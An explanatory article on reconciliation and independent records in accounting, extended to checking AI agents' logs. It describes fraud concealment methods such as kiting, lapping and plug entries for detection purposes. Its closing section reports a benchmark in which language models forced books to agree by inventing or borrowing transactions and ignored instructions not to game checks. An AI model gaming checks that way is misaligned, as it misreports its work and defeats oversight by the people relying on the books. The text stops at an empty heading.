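# Reconciliation against independent records: how it detects errors and fraud, and what it can check about AI agents

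## What reconciliation compares, and whose records

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same events and explaining every difference between them. Companies, auditors and governments use it to find mistakes and theft. Suppose a cashier counts the day's cash, writes $1,840 on a tally sheet and carries the money to the bank. A teller counts it again and credits the shop's account with $1,790. The shop's owner, who saw neither count, compares the tally with the bank's record of the deposit and finds a gap of $50.

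The comparison works because different people wrote the two figures and the cashier cannot change the bank's. A second tally from the cashier would have been of little use to the owner. But the bank teller counts only the money that reaches the counter. If the cashier sells something for $50, pockets the money and leaves the sale off the tally, the tally and the deposit still match. To catch that, the owner needs a record that includes every sale, whether or not the cashier reports it.

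The cashier is an *agent*. An agent acts for someone else and keeps the record being checked, and can be an employee, a company that reports to its shareholders, or a program. The owner is the *principal*, for whom the agent acts. The bank's entry is the *counterpart record*, which the owner compares with the agent's record. It is also an *independent record*, because the cashier does not write it and cannot alter it, forge it or choose which parts of it the owner sees. It lacks *coverage* of sales because it records only deposits, and a sale can happen without a deposit.

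The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sorts the safeguards against such losses by when they act. In the 2025 edition of GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, a preventive control, such as a rule that large payments need a second signature, aims to stop an unwanted event before it happens, and a detective control finds it afterwards. Corrective controls repair the damage or fix the weakness that allowed it. GAO treats them as the step after detection rather than as a separate class.

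Reconciliation is a detective control, so the $50 is already gone when the owner sees the gap. According to GAO, the effectiveness of any detective control depends on how promptly someone corrects the problem. An owner who compares the records once a month may take up to a month to notice a cashier's theft. GAO therefore tells managers to consider preventive controls first, since these generally use resources most efficiently, and to strengthen and speed up detective controls where prevention is not feasible.

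### One sale in the books

Most records that accountants reconcile come from double-entry bookkeeping, which enters every transaction in at least two accounts, with equal total debits and credits. A debit increases an asset, such as cash, while a credit reduces an asset or increases revenue.

Suppose a wholesaler sells a refrigerator to a restaurant for $900, payable in a month. When the wholesaler bills the restaurant, its bookkeeper debits accounts receivable (the money customers owe) and credits revenue. When the restaurant pays, the bookkeeper debits cash and credits accounts receivable, which removes the debt from the books. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the handbook for audits of federal agencies, gives the same two pairs of entries for a typical sale.

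These accounts sit in the *general ledger*, which holds a total for each kind of asset, debt, income and cost. The total for accounts receivable might be $212,000, but it doesn't show which customers owe the money. So the wholesaler also keeps a *subledger*, with a page for each customer. The receivable total in the general ledger is the *control account* for those pages, the figure they should add up to. Once the restaurant has paid, its page shows a balance of zero and the control account is $900 lower.

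Now suppose a salesperson who is short of a quarterly target invents the sale and gives the bookkeeper a false invoice. The bookkeeper debits receivables and credits revenue as before, and the restaurant's page and the control account both rise by $900. Debits equal credits, and the subledger adds up to its control account, although no refrigerator left the warehouse. The totals match because the bookkeeper entered the same amount on both sides, and they would match even if the restaurant did not exist.

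Double entry does help an auditor indirectly. A false figure in one account forces a false figure into at least one other, and GAO's manual describes a strategy that uses this, called directional testing. The auditor tests whether recorded assets and expenses exist and whether any liabilities, equity or revenue are missing, and relies on the links between accounts to cover the rest. The invented sale put a $900 debt among the wholesaler's assets. An auditor who checks whether the restaurant owes that money will find the false revenue along with the false debt.

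The auditor still has to look for evidence outside the books, and the method covers less when the auditor doesn't test the related accounts, as in an audit of the balance sheet alone. It also works only if there is a recorded entry to start from. If an employee sells a refrigerator for cash and keeps the money, and no one records the sale, it will be missing from both receivables and revenue, and the two accounts will still agree with each other.

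### Occurrence and completeness

An invented sale violates what auditors call *occurrence*, meaning that recorded transactions happened, and an unrecorded sale violates *completeness*, meaning that all transactions that happened were recorded. GAO's manual lists both among five claims implicit in any set of accounts; the others concern ownership, amounts and presentation. A company that wants to look profitable has reason to invent sales and leave out debts, while an employee who is stealing is more likely to leave out sales and invent expenses.

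The errors a check can find depend on where the checker starts, so a test for one fault can miss another. To test whether recorded expenses are genuine, GAO has the auditor pick entries from the general ledger and look for the invoice behind each. Starting from the invoices would miss any recorded expense that has no invoice.

To test completeness, the auditor works in the opposite direction, starting from a source likely to contain everything that should be in the books. In GAO's example, the auditor picks shipments from a shipping log, traces each one to recorded revenue, and checks that the revenue reached the general ledger. For unpaid bills, the manual suggests starting from payments made after the year's end and invoices still waiting for payment, then checking that the December accounts include every debt for goods that arrived before the year closed. A company that leaves a debt out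 of its December books will probably pay it in January if it wants to keep the supplier, and the auditor can find the omission by tracing that payment back.

Comparing records in only one direction can miss discrepancies. Suppose the ledger lists sales A, B, C and D, and the warehouse's log lists shipments A, B, C and E. A checker who looks for each ledger sale in the log finds that D has no matching shipment, but never comes across E. Looking for each logged shipment in the ledger reveals that nobody recorded E as a sale, but misses D. If D and E are for the same amount, the totals agree, so comparing only totals reveals neither discrepancy.

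A completeness test can be no more reliable than the log it starts from. GAO's example uses a shipping log that the auditor believes to be "reasonably complete", and the company's own warehouse staff write that log. The same manual ranks data sources roughly by who controls them. Data from an independent source outside the organisation are generally more reliable than internal data. Internal data are more reliable when they come from people independent of the accounting staff and the accounting staff cannot manipulate them.

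Companies divide duties partly so that different people keep the records being compared. Under GAO's control standards, managers should consider separating the authority to approve a transaction, the custody of the goods or money, and the bookkeeping. If the warehouse keeper and the bookkeeper are different people, a third person can check their records against each other. If the two steal together, their records are no longer independent, and comparing them may not reveal the theft. GAO acknowledges that separating duties cannot rule out such collusion.

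### Four procedures and their counterpart records

Accountants use four main procedures of this kind, which differ in what they compare a company's records against. The last column of the table matters most.

| Procedure | The agent's record | The counterpart record | Who writes the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reconciliation | The company's cash account | The bank's statement | The bank |
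| Tie-out | The control account in the general ledger | The subledger | The company itself |
| Physical count | The company's stock records | A count of the goods on the shelves | Whoever counts them |
| Confirmation | A balance or transaction in the company's books | A reply sent directly to the auditor | A customer, supplier, lender or bank |

GAO's definition of reconciliation covers both comparisons between internal records and checks against outside data, such as a bank reconciliation. Checks against outside data are much stronger. A tie-out between internal records will catch a payment that someone posted to the control account but not to the customer's page. It won't catch the made-up refrigerator, because the bookkeeper entered the same false $900 in both places.

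In a physical count, the record to be compared with the control records comes from counting the objects themselves. GAO calls for managers to periodically count assets such as cash, securities, stock and equipment and make this comparison. How independent the count is depends on who does it, since a storekeeper who counts his own store writes both records.

Confirmation relies most on parties outside the company. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, requires in *AS 2310* that the auditor send the request directly to the third party and receive the answer directly, so that the company handles neither. Under the standard, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from the company alone. The standard lists examples of claims that a well-run confirmation can test: that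 cash and receivables exist, that sales occurred, and that the list of debts is complete. Lenders are useful for testing the last claim because they know about loans that the borrower may want to hide.

### What a difference does and does not show

The cashier may have taken the missing $50, or miscounted. A note may have fallen out of the bag on the way, or the teller may have made the mistake. There may also be no loss, because the cashier may have put one envelope into the night safe after closing, and the bank will credit it tomorrow. Accountants call a difference with a legitimate explanation like this a *reconciling item*. The two figures would be the same in all five cases, so comparing them shows that there is a gap and how large it is, but not who caused it or why.

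Most of the work of a reconciliation therefore begins after a gap is found. The agent is often the person best placed to explain the gap, but that explanation is one more statement by the party being checked. GAO's manual has an example of how demanding a checker should be. An auditor expects interest expense of $80 million and finds $95 million in the books. Management answers that it borrowed more this year and that rates went up. GAO rejects this answer as inadequate because it explains why interest would be higher, but not why it would be $15 million higher.

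The acceptable answer gives figures. The average interest rate was 9 percent rather than 8, which accounts for $10 million, and an extra $100 million borrowed for six months accounts for another $4.5 million. The auditor then checks this explanation against letters from the lenders and loan statements. The example compares the books with the auditor's own estimate rather than with a second record, but the same standard is reasonable in a reconciliation. An explanation should account for the amount, and someone other than the agent should be able to confirm it.

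### AI agents and their logs

All of this applies beyond money. GAO uses "validity" here to mean occurrence, with the added condition that the event followed the prescribed procedures. It notes that the objectives of completeness and validity can apply to any activity in an organisation. Programs increasingly carry out some of that activity.

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, chooses actions and uses tools to carry them out. The tools might let it send email, edit files, query a database or pay an invoice. The model itself only produces text, including requests to use tools. Separate software, the *harness*, passes messages to the model, runs the tools it requests and returns the results. The harness usually also writes the *log*, a running record of what happened. For an email, the log might include the recipient, a fingerprint of the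 attachment and the time of sending.

The agent's log corresponds to the cashier's tally, but it comes from several parties. A firm checking its own AI agent can treat the model and the harness as the agent's side. A customer or regulator checking the firm also has to include the firm's staff on that side, since they run the harness and hand over the log.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an AI agent's log has no independent counterpart by default, because the agent's side writes it and nothing else records each action. In an invented teaching case from the same work, a firm's AI agent emails documents to outsiders, and every external email must pass through a mail gateway that other staff run. The agent's log is signed, and each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, which makes later tampering easier to detect. The log passes all its checks, but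 it lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway lists four.

Nothing about the month looks wrong from the log alone. Checking the gateway's record against the log reveals the fourth email, which the log lacks. Checking the log against the gateway's record would reveal any email that the log lists but the gateway never delivered. As with the $50, though, the gap has several possible causes. Zhao names three: the AI agent may have sent the email by a route that its log does not capture, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The case leaves the cause undecided until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, shows who sent the message.

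The gateway also records only email, so it would have had no record if the AI agent had deleted a folder instead. Reconciling any AI agent's log therefore depends on whether there are records of the agent's actions that its own side neither writes nor can alter, and whether those records would show an action the log omits. Where no such records exist, the principal has to work out what the log can establish alone.

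## Why one party's record is not enough to check that party

Suppose the shop's cashier also pays small suppliers in cash. The owner must approve each payment beforehand, and she writes every approval in a notebook she keeps at home. The cashier keeps a list of the payments. At the end of March, his list has two entries, $30 to a window cleaner and $45 to a baker, and her notebook has an approval for each. She wants to conclude that she approved every cash payment in March.

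The records fit a month in which the cashier made only those two payments. They also fit a month in which he gave a friend another $60, took the money from a sale he never rang up, and left the payment off his list. In both cases the list and the notebook would look the same and the till would balance, so the owner can't tell from them whether her conclusion is true.

### The same-records lemma

Zhao states this problem in general terms. A checker applies a rule to the records to reach one of three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. "Undecidable" is never an error, but a rule that always returned it would be useless.

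The lemma concerns two possible histories that leave the same records, where the claim is true in one and false in the other. A sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The rule's verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true.

Suppose that, whatever happened in March, the cashier could have made one more unapproved payment without changing any independent record that the owner reads. Then no sound rule can ever return "supported". If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, consider the same month with one extra unapproved payment that the cashier leaves off his list. The claim is then false but the records are identical, so by the lemma a sound rule cannot return "supported" for either month.

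Reading the records more carefully won't help the owner, and settling for a probability instead of a proof won't help much. She would have exactly the same records whether March was the honest month or the one with the $60 payment, so they don't change the odds between the two. She may have good reasons to trust the cashier, such as ten years without a problem, but his list for March doesn't add to them.

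The same argument applies to approvals. If the cashier kept the notebook himself and wrote "agreed by phone" next to each payment, the notebook could look the same in a month when the owner agreed to nothing. Approvals also need enough detail. A note reading "baker: yes" fits a payment of $45 or $450, so it can't show that the owner approved the amount.

### Why refuting is easier than supporting

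Now suppose the cashier's list has a third entry, $80 to a locksmith, and the notebook has no approval for it. This contradicts the claim that the owner approved every payment. The owner doesn't need to know whether the list is complete, because no other payment, approved or not, could make the claim true.

The refutation depends on the notebook being complete for the whole time in which she could have given the approval. If she has lost the pages for February, she may have approved the locksmith then, so the verdict is "undecidable" and the checker should name the missing pages as the reason. The refutation also requires that the cashier made the payment. The fourth email in Zhao's teaching case doesn't meet the equivalent requirement, because the mail gateway shows only an account that a person could have used as well.

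Supporting the claim takes much more, because the owner has to match every payment to an approval and needs a record that would show any additional payment. She can get closer by restricting how the cashier pays and narrowing the claim to match. If he pays suppliers only with the shop's debit card, she can compare the bank's list of every card payment with her notebook. This would support "I approved every card payment in March" but leave open whether he also paid someone in cash.

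Zhao wants the person making the claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each of them, and the rule for reaching a verdict, all before anyone reads a record. Even then, the coverage result gives only a necessary condition. A check that meets it can still fail, for instance if some actions can bypass the gateway that is supposed to record them all.

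The asymmetry applies to claims about every action, and it reverses for claims that something happened at least once. For example, the baker's own record of receiving $45 could support the claim that the cashier paid the baker in March, but refuting that claim would take a complete record of the baker's receipts.

### What a seal proves

An agent whose record is in doubt may offer to seal it. A *seal* is a computed code that shows whether a record has changed since it was written. Most seals rely on a *hash*, a short string computed from a text so that any edit to the text changes the string. In a *hash chain*, such as the email log in Zhao's teaching case, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so anyone who edits an old entry must also recompute every later one. A *digital signature* is a string that ties a text to the holder of a secret key, because only the holder can produce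 it for that text and other people can check it.

*Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework that Zhao extends, grades the records of AI agents by this kind of protection. The lowest grade has no protection. The next three, in ascending order, are append-only records, from which nobody can delete entries; hash-chained records; and signed records, which a third party can verify without relying on the system that produced them.

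If the cashier both writes the entries and computes the hashes, he could rewrite his whole list and compute a new hash chain that verifies. The owner can detect this by copying down the latest hash every evening. This copy is called a *checkpoint*. If the cashier later rewrote the list, it would no longer produce the hash in her notes.

None of this helps with the $60. The cashier enters two payments and seals them, the owner keeps her checkpoints, and everything verifies whether or not he made a third payment. Zhao proves, as a corollary of the coverage result, that signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of the entries an agent submits cannot justify "supported". The problem also shows up in practice. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness falsify 28 records, and its hash chain verified on all of them.

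Designers of sealed logs have mostly been careful about this limit. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, require the log's keeper to prove that logged events are still there and that the log is consistent with earlier views of it. The cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey protect the entries a machine made before an attacker took it over, but the attacker can still write false entries afterwards. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for sealed logs of AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

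Numbering records can expose some omissions, depending on who assigns the numbers. If the owner gives the cashier a book of numbered payment slips and slip 114 is missing, the owner can see that someone removed it, but a payment made without a slip leaves no gap. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a stronger version for AI agents, in which separate programs called witnesses sit at points an agent must pass through to act, such as tool calls, and number whatever comes through. An entry missing from a watched channel then leaves a gap in the sequence. The design still has to assume that the agent has no unwatched channel.

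### Testing the assumptions

Zhao's proofs rest on a simplified model. It assumes that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent cannot alter or forge those records. It also assumes that an approval entered under someone's account came from that person, and that the agent may omit actions from its own record but never invents them.

All of these assumptions can fail. The owner may have approved the locksmith over the phone and forgotten to write it down, so her notebook wrongly contradicts the claim. If approvals go through an app and the cashier knows her password, he can approve his own payments. Anyone who finds an exception should therefore check whether the approval record is reliable before accusing the agent.

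The assumption that agents never invent actions is hardest to accept where money is involved, since false expenses are a common way to hide theft. Suppose the cashier wrote "$80, locksmith" and kept the money. He made no payment to a locksmith, so "I approved every payment to a supplier" may be true even though he stole $80. To show that the entry was false, the owner would need evidence about the payment from someone else, such as the locksmith.

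These failures weaken refutations, but the lemma still holds because it needs only one pair of histories with the same records and different answers. Allowing for forgetful owners and inventive cashiers adds possible histories without removing any, so every undecidable verdict remains undecidable, and some verdicts of "contradicted" and "supported" become undecidable too. Weakening the assumptions therefore makes the agent's own record less useful for checking the agent.

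### Degrees of independence

In the model, a record's writer is either independent or not, but most real records are only partly independent. For example, the bank writes the shop's statement, but the cashier may download it and pass it to the owner. How far the owner can rely on it depends on who wrote it, who can change it, how it reached her, who chose it, and who gains if it is wrong.

Auditors have a ranking that covers part of this. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the general standard on audit evidence, again ranks knowledgeable outsiders above the company's own sources. It also ranks evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and originals above copies. Information that passes through the company's systems is more reliable when the company's controls over it work. The ranking covers who produced the evidence, whether it could have been altered, and how it reached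 the auditor. Rules about selection and motive appear elsewhere, including in the standard on confirmations.

| Question | How a bank statement could fail | What PCAOB standards ask of auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The cashier typed it on the bank's letterhead | Generally rate knowledgeable outside sources above internal ones |
| Who can change it? | The bank sent a spreadsheet and the cashier edited it | Test outside data supplied by the company for changes, or test the company's controls over it |
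| By what route did it arrive? | The cashier collected it and passed it on | Send confirmation requests and receive the replies directly |
| Who chose it? | The cashier handed over one account's statement and kept back another's | Select the items to confirm themselves |
| Who gains if it is wrong? | A bank employee shares in the theft | Consider what they know of a third party's motives and bias |

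Companies often give auditors electronic copies of documents that came from outsiders, such as purchase orders and shipping papers, and could edit them first. For financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, auditors have to learn how the company received and handled such data and then test either the data or the controls over it. The audit regulator, the PCAOB, said in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) that it won't object if auditors skip the separate testing after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility that changes have made the data unreliable.

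AS 1105 treats reliability separately from relevance, which depends partly on whether a test looks for overstatement or understatement. Coverage is a question of relevance, so a statement that the owner collects from the bank herself does well on all five questions but still does not cover cash sales.

The standard also has a rule, similar to the lemma, that asking the company's staff is not by itself sufficient evidence for a relevant claim in the accounts. The rule is looser than Zhao's result because auditors aim to reduce the risk of error to an acceptably low level and don't need to rule out every other history.

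### When several records fail together

An owner who doubts one counterpart record might collect more, which helps if the records fail independently. AS 1105 states that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, and a small formula shows why.

Suppose the cashier has entered a falsehood, and the owner compares his list with *k* counterpart records. With probability *c*, something has compromised all of them at once. Perhaps the cashier can edit every file, or all the records are copies of one document. In that case all of them miss the falsehood. Otherwise, with probability 1 − *c*, each record misses it with probability *q*, independently of the rest, and all of them miss it with probability *q* multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance that the owner finds nothing is

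*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*k*

The table uses *q* = 0.1, so each record alone misses one falsehood in ten. It compares fully separate records with records that have a 5% chance of failing together.

| Number of records | Chance of a miss if *c* = 0 | Chance of a miss if *c* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 5.0% |

A second record is well worth having in both cases. With shared failure, a third record lowers the chance of a miss by less than one percentage point, and no number of records lowers it below 5%. An owner who ignored shared failure would believe that, out of a thousand falsehoods, three records miss one, when they miss about fifty.

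*q* also depends on the falsehood. If a payment leaves no trace in any of the counterpart records, *q* is 1, so under the formula the check always misses it, however many records there are.

Safety systems with backup parts have the same problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a "beta factor" model in its handbook for risk analysts, in which some fraction of a component's failures affects the whole group at once. In the example above, that fraction is about a third (5 out of 14.5). *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, reports that a standard industrial checklist gives between 1% and 10% for sensors. If the fraction for records were 10%, and each record still had a 14.5% chance of missing, the floor would be about 1.5% instead of 5%. The 5% is only an illustration, and the formula is crude because it treats shared failure as all or nothing. The NRC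 notes that plants have generally moved to models in which two components out of three can fail together, as two records out of three might if one clerk kept both.

Agreement between records also gives only limited assurance. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. The model includes a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case every witness picks the suspect with 90% probability, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees lowers it. Witnesses who miss a guilty suspect about half the time rarely all agree, so bias becomes the more likely explanation.

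Bank records are much more accurate than eyewitnesses, so agreement among them is normal and the effect should be weaker. Still, an honest cashier's list usually differs a little from the bank statement because some deposits clear late. If the list and the statement the cashier brings match to the cent every month, the owner has some reason to ask whether the cashier wrote both.

The owner can do more about *c* than about *k*. Rausand and Lundteigen list features that make parts fail together, including shared software, staff, procedures and location, and all of these apply to records too. If she replaces a record from her own office with one from a supplier and so cuts *c* from 5% to 2.5%, two records miss the falsehood 3.5% of the time. With *c* still at 5%, even a hundred records would miss it more often than that.

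## Bank reconciliation

A bank statement lists every payment into and out of an account, including any withdrawals that the company's bookkeeper left out of the books. Most companies can get one every month for little or nothing, so it is a natural first record to use when checking an agent who handles money.

### Working through one month

Suppose the refrigerator wholesaler closes its books for March, and an accountant who handles none of its money prepares the reconciliation. She gets the statement directly from the bank and matches each line to an entry in the wholesaler's cash account. She then looks for entries that have no matching line on the statement.

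Four differences remain. The wholesaler deposited $3,400 on the evening of March 31, and the bank credited it the next day. Accountants call this a *deposit in transit*. The wholesaler had also sent suppliers $7,150 in cheques that they hadn't yet cashed, known as *outstanding cheques*. The statement also shows a $50 bank fee and the return of a customer's $150 cheque for lack of funds, neither of which is in the wholesaler's books.

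The accountant adjusts each balance for the items that its keeper had not yet recorded.

| Bank's side | Amount ($) | Books' side | Amount ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on the statement | 51,750 | Balance in the cash account | 48,200 |
| Add deposits in transit | 3,400 | Less bank fee | 50 |
| Less outstanding cheques | 7,150 | Less returned cheque | 150 |
| Adjusted balance | 48,000 | Adjusted balance | 48,000 |

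Only the items on the books' side need entries, because the bank will eventually process the deposit and the cheques. The bookkeeper credits cash with $200, debits bank charges with $50, and debits accounts receivable with the other $150, which the customer owes again.

If the adjusted balances had differed, the accountant would have had to investigate until she could explain the gap. Even when they agree, she has to check a month later that each item on her list appears on the April statement. A deposit in transit should arrive within a day or two. A supplier may take weeks to cash a cheque, but a cheque still outstanding after several months may have been lost in the post, or its payee may not exist.

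### How a theft shows up and how a clerk can hide it

Now suppose that on March 20 a clerk takes $2,000 of customers' cash that the bookkeeper has already recorded as received, and makes no entry for taking it. The money never reaches the bank, so the statement ends at $49,750 instead of $51,750. The adjusted balances are now $46,000 for the bank and $48,000 for the books, and no fee or late deposit explains the difference.

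If the clerk prepares the reconciliation himself, he can list $5,400 as in transit instead of $3,400. Then $49,750 plus $5,400 less $7,150 gives $48,000, and the worksheet balances. But if his list were correct, the bank would credit $5,400 in the first days of April, and it credits only $3,400. Anyone who compares the March list with the April statement will see that $2,000 never arrived.

He can postpone this by paying in $2,000 of April's cash as if it were the missing deposit. April's takings are then $2,000 short, so he needs another false item at the end of April. The dates also look odd, because a deposit recorded in March reaches the bank in mid-April.

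Another option is to leave a genuine $2,000 cheque off the list of outstanding cheques. The bank's side becomes $49,750 plus $3,400 less $5,150, again $48,000. When the supplier cashes the cheque in April, the accountant will find that the bank paid a March cheque missing from the March list.

What the reconciliation shows also depends on how the clerk took the money. If he had written himself a cheque and not recorded it, the balances would be the same as in this case, but the statement would show a $2,000 payment with no matching entry in the books. If he had taken the cash before anyone recorded the sale, there would be no gap, as with the cashier's unrecorded $50.

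### Cut-off statements and floated cheques

An auditor checking the March 31 balance may not want to wait for the full April statement, since waiting would also give the clerk a month to repair the gap. She can ask the bank to send her directly a *cut-off statement* covering only the first week or two of April. She checks that each deposit in transit arrived promptly and that the list of outstanding cheques includes every cheque dated March or earlier that the bank paid in April.

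The second check catches a fraud called *kiting*, which exploits the time a cheque takes to clear. Suppose the wholesaler has another account at a different bank. On March 31 the clerk, who is still $2,000 short, writes a $2,000 cheque on that account, pays it into the main account and leaves it out of the March books. The main bank credits the money the same day, so its statement shows $51,750 again and the account reconciles without any false items. The other bank hasn't yet paid the cheque, so that account reconciles too, even though the company is counting the same $2,000 in both accounts.

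On April 2 the other bank pays a cheque dated March 31 that is missing from the March list of outstanding cheques. The auditor will see this only if she also has a cut-off statement for that account, so she needs one for every account that could have supplied the money. Immediate electronic transfers make kiting harder because both banks record them on the same day.

### The proof of cash

An ordinary reconciliation compares balances on one date. A *proof of cash* also compares the month's total receipts and payments, using four columns. The figures below extend the March example, assuming no theft.

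| ($) | February 28 balance | March receipts | March payments | March 31 balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | 45,100 | 60,500 | 53,850 | 51,750 |
| February deposits in transit | +2,900 | −2,900 | | |
| March deposits in transit | | +3,400 | | +3,400 |
| February outstanding cheques | −6,000 | | −6,000 | |
| March outstanding cheques | | | +7,150 | −7,150 |
| Adjusted bank figures | 42,000 | 61,000 | 55,000 | 48,000 |
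| Company's books | 42,000 | 61,000 | 54,800 | 48,200 |
| Fee and returned cheque | | | +200 | −200 |
| Adjusted book figures | 42,000 | 61,000 | 55,000 | 48,000 |

The adjustments move each item into the month when the company recorded it. For example, the $2,900 in transit at the end of February reached the bank in March, but the company had received it in February, so the accountant subtracts it from the bank's March receipts. The accountant can check the arithmetic in every row that starts from a balance, because the opening figure plus receipts less payments should equal the closing figure.

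The middle columns help catch a clerk who delays posting a receipt. Suppose he writes himself a $2,000 cheque on March 5 and doesn't record it. On March 25 a customer pays $2,000 into the bank account, and he leaves that out of the books too. The omissions cancel out, so the closing balances agree. In the proof of cash, however, adjusted bank receipts are $63,000 but book receipts are $61,000, and adjusted bank payments are $57,000 but book payments are $55,000.

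The customer has paid but still appears to owe $2,000. To avoid a complaint, the clerk posts the payment in April and holds back another customer's payment to cover the shortfall. This is a form of *lapping*, in which a thief uses each customer's payment to hide the theft of an earlier one.

A proof of cash can miss other forms of lapping. Suppose the clerk pockets $500 in cash from a customer named Ames, then records a later $500 bank transfer from Brook as Ames's payment. The bank received $500 and the books show $500, so every column agrees. To catch this, the accountant would have to compare the payer's name on the bank's record with the name in the books, not just the amounts.

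### How software matches transactions

A company with thousands of transactions a month usually matches them with software that applies the strictest rules first. *Exact matching* pairs a bank line with a book entry when the amount and a reference, such as a cheque number, are the same. Without a reference, the software relies on the amount and date. If the company owes a supplier two payments of $500 in the same week, the software may pair a bank line with the wrong one. The totals will still be right, but a person looking for a missing payment may investigate the wrong invoice.

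*One-to-many matching* deals with a single bank line that covers several book entries, as when a card company pays a shop for a whole day's sales at once. The software looks for a group of entries that adds up to the deposit, but an unrelated group may add up to it by chance. Twenty unmatched entries can form 1,048,575 different groups. If the entries are in whole dollars and total $10,000, there are only 10,000 possible sums, so each sum has about 105 groups on average. Even with amounts in cents, there is about one group per possible sum on average. To avoid coincidental matches, the software should consider only entries that share a detail such as a customer or batch number.

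*Tolerance matching* accepts small differences in amount or date, for example up to $5 or three days, to allow for fees, exchange rates and slow processing. But a clerk who takes $4 from each of 500 payments a month can steal $2,000 without producing an unmatched item. The company can limit this by having someone review the total of the accepted differences.

Real transactions often need several rules together. One task in *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark for language models, is to find the entry in one ledger that does not reconcile with a second ledger. The ledgers have 8, 14 or 22 entries, and the harder versions add date tolerances, fees, payments split over several lines, and batches combined into one line. In 100 of the items, every entry reconciles and the right answer is "none", so a model that always picks an entry will get those wrong.

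Matching rules have to balance the cost of false matches against the cost of unmatched items. Suppose it costs $4 of an employee's time to check a proposed match, and a false match costs the company $200 on average. If *p* is the probability that a match is false, accepting it without a check costs 200*p* dollars on average, so the company should accept it automatically only if *p* is below 2%.

This calculation works better for mistakes than for fraud. A thief can choose amounts and dates that the software will accept, so an estimate of *p* from past clerical errors will be too low for a thief's entries. A false match also closes both items, so nobody is likely to look at them again. Stricter rules would send more fraudulent entries to a person for review, but a reviewer with 900 open items to clear by a deadline may approve them anyway.

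### Who should not prepare the reconciliation

Nobody who receives cash, makes deposits, signs cheques or posts entries to the cash account should prepare the reconciliation. The clerk could hide his theft with a false $5,400 deposit because he both took the money and wrote the list that explained why it was missing. A bookkeeper who never handles cash is a safer choice, but could still hide their own errors.

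The preparer also shouldn't be able to post corrections without someone else's approval, since that would let them remove any gap they find. In a small firm, the owner can do the reconciliation herself, or at least receive the statement directly, see the list of reconciling items and follow up the old ones. Signing the finished worksheet adds little if she has seen only that the two totals match.

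### Making the books fit the bank

It is often easier to change the books than to forge a bank statement. This can be done with a *plug entry*, an invented entry made only so that the books agree with the bank's record. In the original theft, the bank's side was $46,000 and the books' side was $48,000. The clerk could record a $2,000 payment for repairs that never took place, which would bring the books down to $46,000.

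Unlike the false deposit, this will not show up in the April balance. An accountant who matches entries one by one will still find that a $2,000 deposit and a $2,000 repair payment are missing from the statement, but software that offsets unmatched entries against each other might clear the pair.

If the clerk had instead written himself a cheque, the false repair entry would match a genuine $2,000 bank payment, and the reconciliation would not reveal the theft. It would confirm that the company made the payment, but the reason for it would still come only from the clerk. To check that reason, someone would have to ask for the repair invoice, look at the payee on the cheque or phone the repair firm.

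Plug entries don't always hide theft. A tired bookkeeper whose books are $37 out at the end of the month may charge the difference to miscellaneous expenses. But a small net difference can conceal much larger errors. If the books omit a $5,000 receipt and a $5,037 payment, the gap is $37. An entry that equals the gap, has no supporting document and appears just before the month closes is worth checking.

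### AI models that forced the books to agree

Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, saw language models do something similar in AccountingBench, a test it published in July 2025. Each model had to close a year of a real software company's books, one month at a time. The models could query the company's records and write their own programs. Members of the team said on Hacker News that they had also given the models eight months of earlier transactions to show how the company classified its costs.

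In the launch note on frontpage, a team member reported that Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 4 were within 1% of the human accountants' figures in the first month. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's finding that balances later diverged by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Penrose charted the best of three runs for each model, so a typical run may have been worse. The test covered only one company.

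The models kept passing the reconciliation checks even as the books became inaccurate. According to Penrose, they could pass a check by inventing transactions or using unrelated ones to make the totals match. In one log, a model struggling with sign errors wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". In a ledger with enough entries, such a search will often succeed by coincidence, as with the one-to-many matches.

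When told not to game the checks, the models gamed them less often at first but eventually ignored the instruction. Overlong conversations cannot fully explain this, because the team cleared each model's working memory every month, leaving it access to its past decisions and comments. Errors still carried over through the books. One bank account's opening balance differed from the bank's statement by more than $100,000, and the models tended to do nothing about such problems or make one superficial attempt to fix them.

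A human accountant who finds a $100,000 difference in an opening balance should resolve it before closing another month. In AccountingBench, the same model posted the entries, prepared the reconciliation and could keep changing the books until the check passed. A company would normally divide these duties among different people, and telling the model to be honest did not separate them.

### What newer models do

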